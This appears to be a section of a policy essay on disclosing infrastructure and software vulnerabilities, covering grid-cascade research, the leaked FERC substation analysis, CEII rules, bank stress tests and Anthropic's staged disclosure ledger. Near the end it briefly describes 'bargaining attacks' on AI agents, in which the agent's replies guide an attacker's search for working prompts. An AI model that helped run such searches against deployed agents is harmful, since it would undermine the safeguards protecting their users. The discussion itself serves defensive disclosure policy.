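In the 2009 paper *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid*, Wang and Rong concluded that attacking parts of the grid that carry little power could cause disproportionately large failures. On 10 March 2010, the military strategist Larry Wortzel told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese researchers had published a way to bring down the entire US grid by attacking a small part of it. Wang, a graduate student at Dalian University of Technology in China, replied that the aim had been to make grids more stable, according to the Benton Institute's *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US*. The security researcher Nart Villeneuve, quoted in China Digital Times' *Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in U.S* (2010), warned that reading every such move as hostile "builds paranoia into the system".

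The paper's model was also a poor guide to real grids. It treated the grid as an abstract network in which a failed node's load passes to its nearest neighbours. In a real grid, the flows change everywhere at once, and the next failure may be a hundred miles away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated cascades with power-flow equations on a test grid and 40 areas of the eastern US grid. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power cut off 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. They measured the load on a node differently from Wang and Rong, and their model is also simplified, but the gap between 72% and 5% is large.

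An attacker who followed the 2009 paper would probably have chosen poor targets, and a government would have protected the wrong substations, which Hines called "a massive waste of resources" in Brown (2010), *Bringing down the electric grid*. Because the paper was public, other researchers could correct it. They used restricted grid data with the locations deleted and published only averages, so their correction didn't identify specific targets. It did imply that attackers should aim for the busiest substations, but this is unsurprising. Hines added that even losing the biggest substation sometimes caused little damage, and that working out how to make the grid fail takes "an incredible amount of information".

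### The leaked substation analysis

In early 2013, the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) asked staff to identify the most critical US substations and simulate their loss. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), FERC began sharing the results with industry and federal officials that March without first checking whether the material was classified. Staff worried that terrorists could use the results, and had recipients sign non-disclosure agreements. The chairman later told the inspectors that the data came from public sources and that FERC shared the results to get utilities to improve security.

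On 12 March 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to the analysis, losing just nine substations could black out the whole country (Courthouse News). The newspaper didn't name the critical substations, but FERC's acting chair said the article still gave people who wished to do harm a "roadmap" (LaFleur 2014, *Testimony of Cheryl A. LaFleur*).

In April, the inspector general warned that the material might be classified. In August, the Energy Department decided that it wasn't, partly because the analysis made "highly unlikely assumptions". It assumed peak output at the targeted power stations, the failure of every safety system and no ability to rebuild the substations. The department concluded that even then, islands of the grid would keep their power. Officials also feared that classification would stop them from sharing the analysis with the utilities that had to act on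 it. The inspector general disagreed, because the government can give security clearances to industry staff.

Newspaper readers learned about a possible catastrophe but not about the assumptions that made it doubtful. The number nine was of little use to attackers without the names, although the article may have encouraged some attackers to look for the names.

It is also unclear how much the publicity sped up repairs. On 7 March, five days before the article, FERC had already ordered new security standards that would require owners to identify their critical facilities, assess the threats to them and plan their protection. FERC approved the resulting standard that November in *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014). Earlier publicity may have contributed to the order, since national media had mentioned the analysis in February. An attack on a California substation in April 2013 had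 also drawn attention to the problem.

### US rules on grid information

In December 2015, Congress strengthened protection for what FERC calls Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), which covers parts of the high-voltage grid whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The law exempts CEII from federal, state and local disclosure laws. RTO Insider's *FERC OKs Information Security, FOIA Rules* describes the provisions as "both a vindication and a rebuke" of the former chairman's campaign to publicise the grid's weaknesses.

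FERC wrote the current rule in 2016 and had not updated it by June 2026. Outsiders, including researchers, can request CEII if FERC finds that they have a legitimate need and they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone who breaks the agreement may face civil or criminal penalties. In 2015, before the rule, the inspector general had found no penalty for people outside the federal service who disclosed sensitive but unclassified information.

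The rule covers only information that a federal agency has produced or received. Grid operators, developers and consultants often exchange the same data without the rule's protection. The rule also seems not to cover a list of worst outages that a university computes from public data and never sends to a federal agency.

In ISO New England's *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026), six grid operators and eight utilities asked FERC to address the gaps in data sharing. They want stricter and more uniform agreements, possibly requiring recipients to confirm that they follow specific security practices. New York's grid operator alone has recently processed between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year. The petitioners cite AI as one reason to act, because someone could use it to combine many disclosures that each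 look harmless. They also warn that overly strict rules could block research on making the grid safer.

### Why deadlines suit software

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the developer privately and publishes the details after a deadline. The usual deadline is 90 days, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. The deadline gives the developer time to write a patch and a reason not to delay, and once the patch exists, every user can easily install it.

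Many users install patches late, however, and attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixed, so releasing one starts a second race between users and attackers. AI models are very effective at recognising known flaws in unpatched systems, as Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns.

A 90-day deadline would usually expire long before a utility could build a new line or replace a large transformer. High-voltage transformers make up less than 3% of US transformers but carry 60% to 70% of the country's electricity. When the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* appeared, industry and government had already worked for more than ten years on protecting and replacing the high-voltage ones. A deadline could work for quicker measures, such as posting guards or running the grid with larger safety margins, with the exact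 scenario kept private until the permanent repair.

Markets often have no single owner who can fix a weakness. Changing what an order book displays may require an exchange, its regulator and its members to agree, and if traders sell only because they expect others to sell, none of them can fix the problem alone. Private warnings can also do harm, because a trader who learns of the weakness first can profit from it. A researcher should therefore probably tell the exchange and the regulator, but not the traders.

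### Bank stress tests

Publishing a bank's weakness can cause the bank to fail, if depositors read the result and withdraw their money. But withholding the results can also cause withdrawals. Suppose depositors leave any bank that they think has more than a 10% chance of being weak. If they know that 5 of 100 banks are weak, but not which, they give each bank a 5% chance of being weak and nobody leaves. Publishing the names would start runs on those five. If 20 are weak, the chance is 20% and depositors leave all 100 banks. In that case, publishing the names would prevent runs on the 80 sound banks.

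Publishing the results thus tends to calm depositors who already fear the worst and alarm the rest. It calms fearful depositors only if they trust the test, and a test that every bank passes may not convince anyone. A supervisor can reduce the alarm by arranging new capital for the weak banks before announcing the results. Publishing only sector-wide figures avoids naming weak banks, but doesn't help depositors identify the sound ones.

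If banks see the worst-case scenario before the test, they can sell the assets it hits and stay exposed to other shocks.

### Staged release at Anthropic

AI models have greatly increased the number of software flaws to disclose. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 large organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws. Confidentiality agreements at first limited what these organisations could share. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened the limits in May, after lawmakers and others objected that smaller organisations were missing warnings. One congressman urged OpenAI and other competitors to allow similar sharing.

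For flaws in open-source software, Anthropic publishes a ledger that reveals each finding in stages:

1. Before the developers know, the ledger shows only a date and a hash, a code that a program computes from the text of the finding.
2. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, the ledger adds its severity and the date of discovery.
3. After the disclosure period, the ledger adds the name of the software and the type of flaw.

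Nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to a long text, but anyone can later hash the published details and check that the result matches. This proves that Anthropic had the finding earlier and hasn't altered it. Grid researchers could do the same, but a finding such as "lines 12 and 40" is so short that an attacker could hash every possible pair and look for a match. To prevent this, the researchers would have to add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep the number secret until publication.

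By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. In May, when Coopersmith (2026) described *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the totals were 1,596 flaws and 281 projects. Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws (12%). Some reports were recent, and the 3,225 sent to developers without an outside check may include false alarms. Human review is the slowest step, and of the 6,009 flaws that outside firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had reached developers after that check.

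Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The change applies to flaws it reports from January 2027. Developers who are making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. After a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before it publishes full technical details. It also tries to agree with each project on a manageable number of reports.

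Deadlines create pressure only if the finder keeps to them. In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck noted that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day deadline unpublished and another 168 would reach it within a month. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, and by November its dashboard included details of many flaws.

### When anyone can rerun the search

A capable AI model can turn a published method into working code, so withholding the code protects less than it used to. This strengthens the case for openness only if AI helps attackers who haven't read the publication proportionally more than those who have. In the earlier example, if AI raises the monthly chance of an attack on a secret weakness from 1% to 4%, while the chance after publication stays at 5%, keeping the weakness secret for 24 months carries a 62% chance of an attack. Publication is then safer if it shortens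 the repair to less than 19 months. But if AI multiplies both chances by four, to 4% and 20%, the repair has to take less than 4.4 months, almost the same limit as without AI.

Finding worst-case failures in a real power grid requires accurate data about that grid, which is scarce. While those data stay restricted, researchers can publish methods and test-network results fairly safely, because utilities can run the search on better data than attackers have. The utilities' advantage shrinks if AI can build a good enough model of the grid from public sources. The former FERC chairman's account suggests that much of the material was already public in 2013.

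An attacker who targets an AI agent may need no restricted data, because the agent's replies can guide the search. The bargaining attacks on language models took only about 60 candidate prompts. Keeping such a method secret would protect very little, so it makes more sense to give the working prompts to the developer and then publish the method. The developer should repeat the search after repairing the agent.

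Defenders can also use AI to search more often, but they still have to fix the flaws they find. Patches were known for only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so helping developers fix the worst ones may do more good than sending them more findings.
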